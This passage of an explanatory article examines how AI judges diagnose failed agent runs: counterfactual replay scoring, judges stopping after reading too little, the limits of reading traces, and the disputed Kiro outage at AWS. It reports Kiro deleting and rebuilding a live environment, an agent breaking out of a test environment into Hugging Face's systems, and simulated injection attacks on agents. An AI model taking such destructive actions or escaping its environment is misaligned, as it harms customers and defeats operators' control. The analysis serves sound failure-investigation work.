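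*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by testing the fix it proposes. The failures come from AI agents that run the back office of a simulated online shop, with tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A judge reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also has the agent repeat its original action and continue five times. The judge's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the placebo.

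The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When the software picked a step at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded with no repair.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models tested on 62 failures, with 51.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis note that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single replacement may not fix.

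Their results also suggest that a model that agrees with others about the cause of a failure may not be the best at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. A successful repair also doesn't always show where the failure began. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and sends the wrong amount at step 40, an investigator can rescue the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the amount.

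### Why judges settle early

Raj and colleagues studied much longer records, 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, and people labelled the first error that mattered in each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a judge's answers that are right with the share of true causes it finds. The researchers then asked it, over three more turns, to challenge its own answer and search for evidence it hadn't read, and its score rose to 0.608. When they asked it only to reconsider, it scored 0.479.

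The comparison suggests that the first answer is often worse because the judge has read too little. In a long record, the evidence may be sparse and far from the visible failure. A judge that opens a few files will probably find some mistake that could explain the result, and it tends to stop there. On another benchmark, where a typical record had 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 distinct tokens of text before its first answer. Asking it to reconsider brought the total to 21,000, and asking it to search brought it to 24,000. A majority vote of four separate readings scored lower than one reading, perhaps because each reading stopped at a similar point.

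More searching doesn't always help. With extra searches, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 on the 50 long records, but it rose just as much when the model was asked only to reconsider. On the short Who&When records, its score fell from 0.516 to 0.437 with the extra searches. Raj and colleagues think that when a judge has already read everything, further questions only pressure it to change a correct answer.

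Some of the 50 failures were caused by the benchmark itself, for example because a service was down or the grading didn't match the instructions. Opus 4.8 recognised only 5% of these on its first reading and 50% after one further turn, with no false alarms either time. A business that accepts a judge's first answer could easily blame the model for a failure caused by a connector.

Human investigators also need to read the records several times. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and Raj and colleagues report that each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

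### Why reading is weaker than testing

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that even a judge that reads the whole finished trace can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In one collection of simulated attacks on agents, the harmful content arrived in a response from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. That makes such responses look especially dangerous, but 84.6% of the test tasks used that route. After adjustment for other differences, the data were compatible with service responses being more dangerous than local files, less dangerous or equally dangerous.

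The shop could make the same mistake with its stale page if it doesn't also check how often the page appears behind good replies.

Reading a trace is even less suited to finding joint causes. The trace of the refund message records what happened with the new prompt and the stale page together, which is one cell of the shop's table. It cannot show the failure rates of the other three combinations, because that customer never encountered them. A judge may correctly suspect that the two changes interact, but the engineers still have to run the other combinations to find out.

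Engineers should also check that a tool described as testing causes runs the system with the proposed change. Bonagiri and colleagues' software, CausalFlow, proposes three replacements for each step of a failed run and counts the step as a cause if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (43%) across four benchmarks, but it ran the altered version only on the programming benchmark. On the other three, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted whether the replacement would have worked. Such a prediction can help an engineer choose what to test, but it has the same weakness as any other judgement based on reading alone.

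### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer service for 13 hours. An AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let AI tools resolve problems without intervening, and that the resulting outages were small but foreseeable.

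Amazon publicly rejected this account and attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The company said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It argued the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to examine their spending, in one region of mainland China. Afterwards Amazon introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

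Both accounts call for caution, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. But they disagree more about which event to call the cause than about what happened, and a table like the shop's makes this easier to see.

| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer without Kiro | No deletion | A deletion if the engineer chooses it |
| Kiro | The system refuses the deletion or asks for approval | The outage |

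If the table is right, the outage needed both a choice to delete the environment and permission to do it. Amazon's argument concerns the upper right cell. An engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but how often one would matters more. Suppose an engineer would delete it in 1 of 1,000 such tasks and Kiro in 1 of 50. Using Kiro would then have made the outage 20 times as likely, even with the same permissions. If the two rates were equal, Amazon would have a much better case for leaving the AI out of the explanation.

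Neither side published such rates. Amazon could estimate Kiro's rate by giving Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment, with the original instructions and permissions. For a fair comparison, engineers or other tools would also need to attempt the task.

Even exact rates wouldn't establish who was responsible. Amazon employed the engineer, controlled the permissions and built the agent, so blaming the "user" instead of the AI only moved the blame within one company. The distinction would have mattered much more if a customer's engineer had used Kiro on the customer's own systems. If the customer had agreed to restrict the agent's permissions, it could be responsible even if the agent's choice had added most of the risk. Amazon might have owed the customer a clearer warning or a safer default, even though the deletion needed the customer's permission. To judge responsibility,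 an investigator would need the contract, the product's warnings and evidence of what each party knew at the time.
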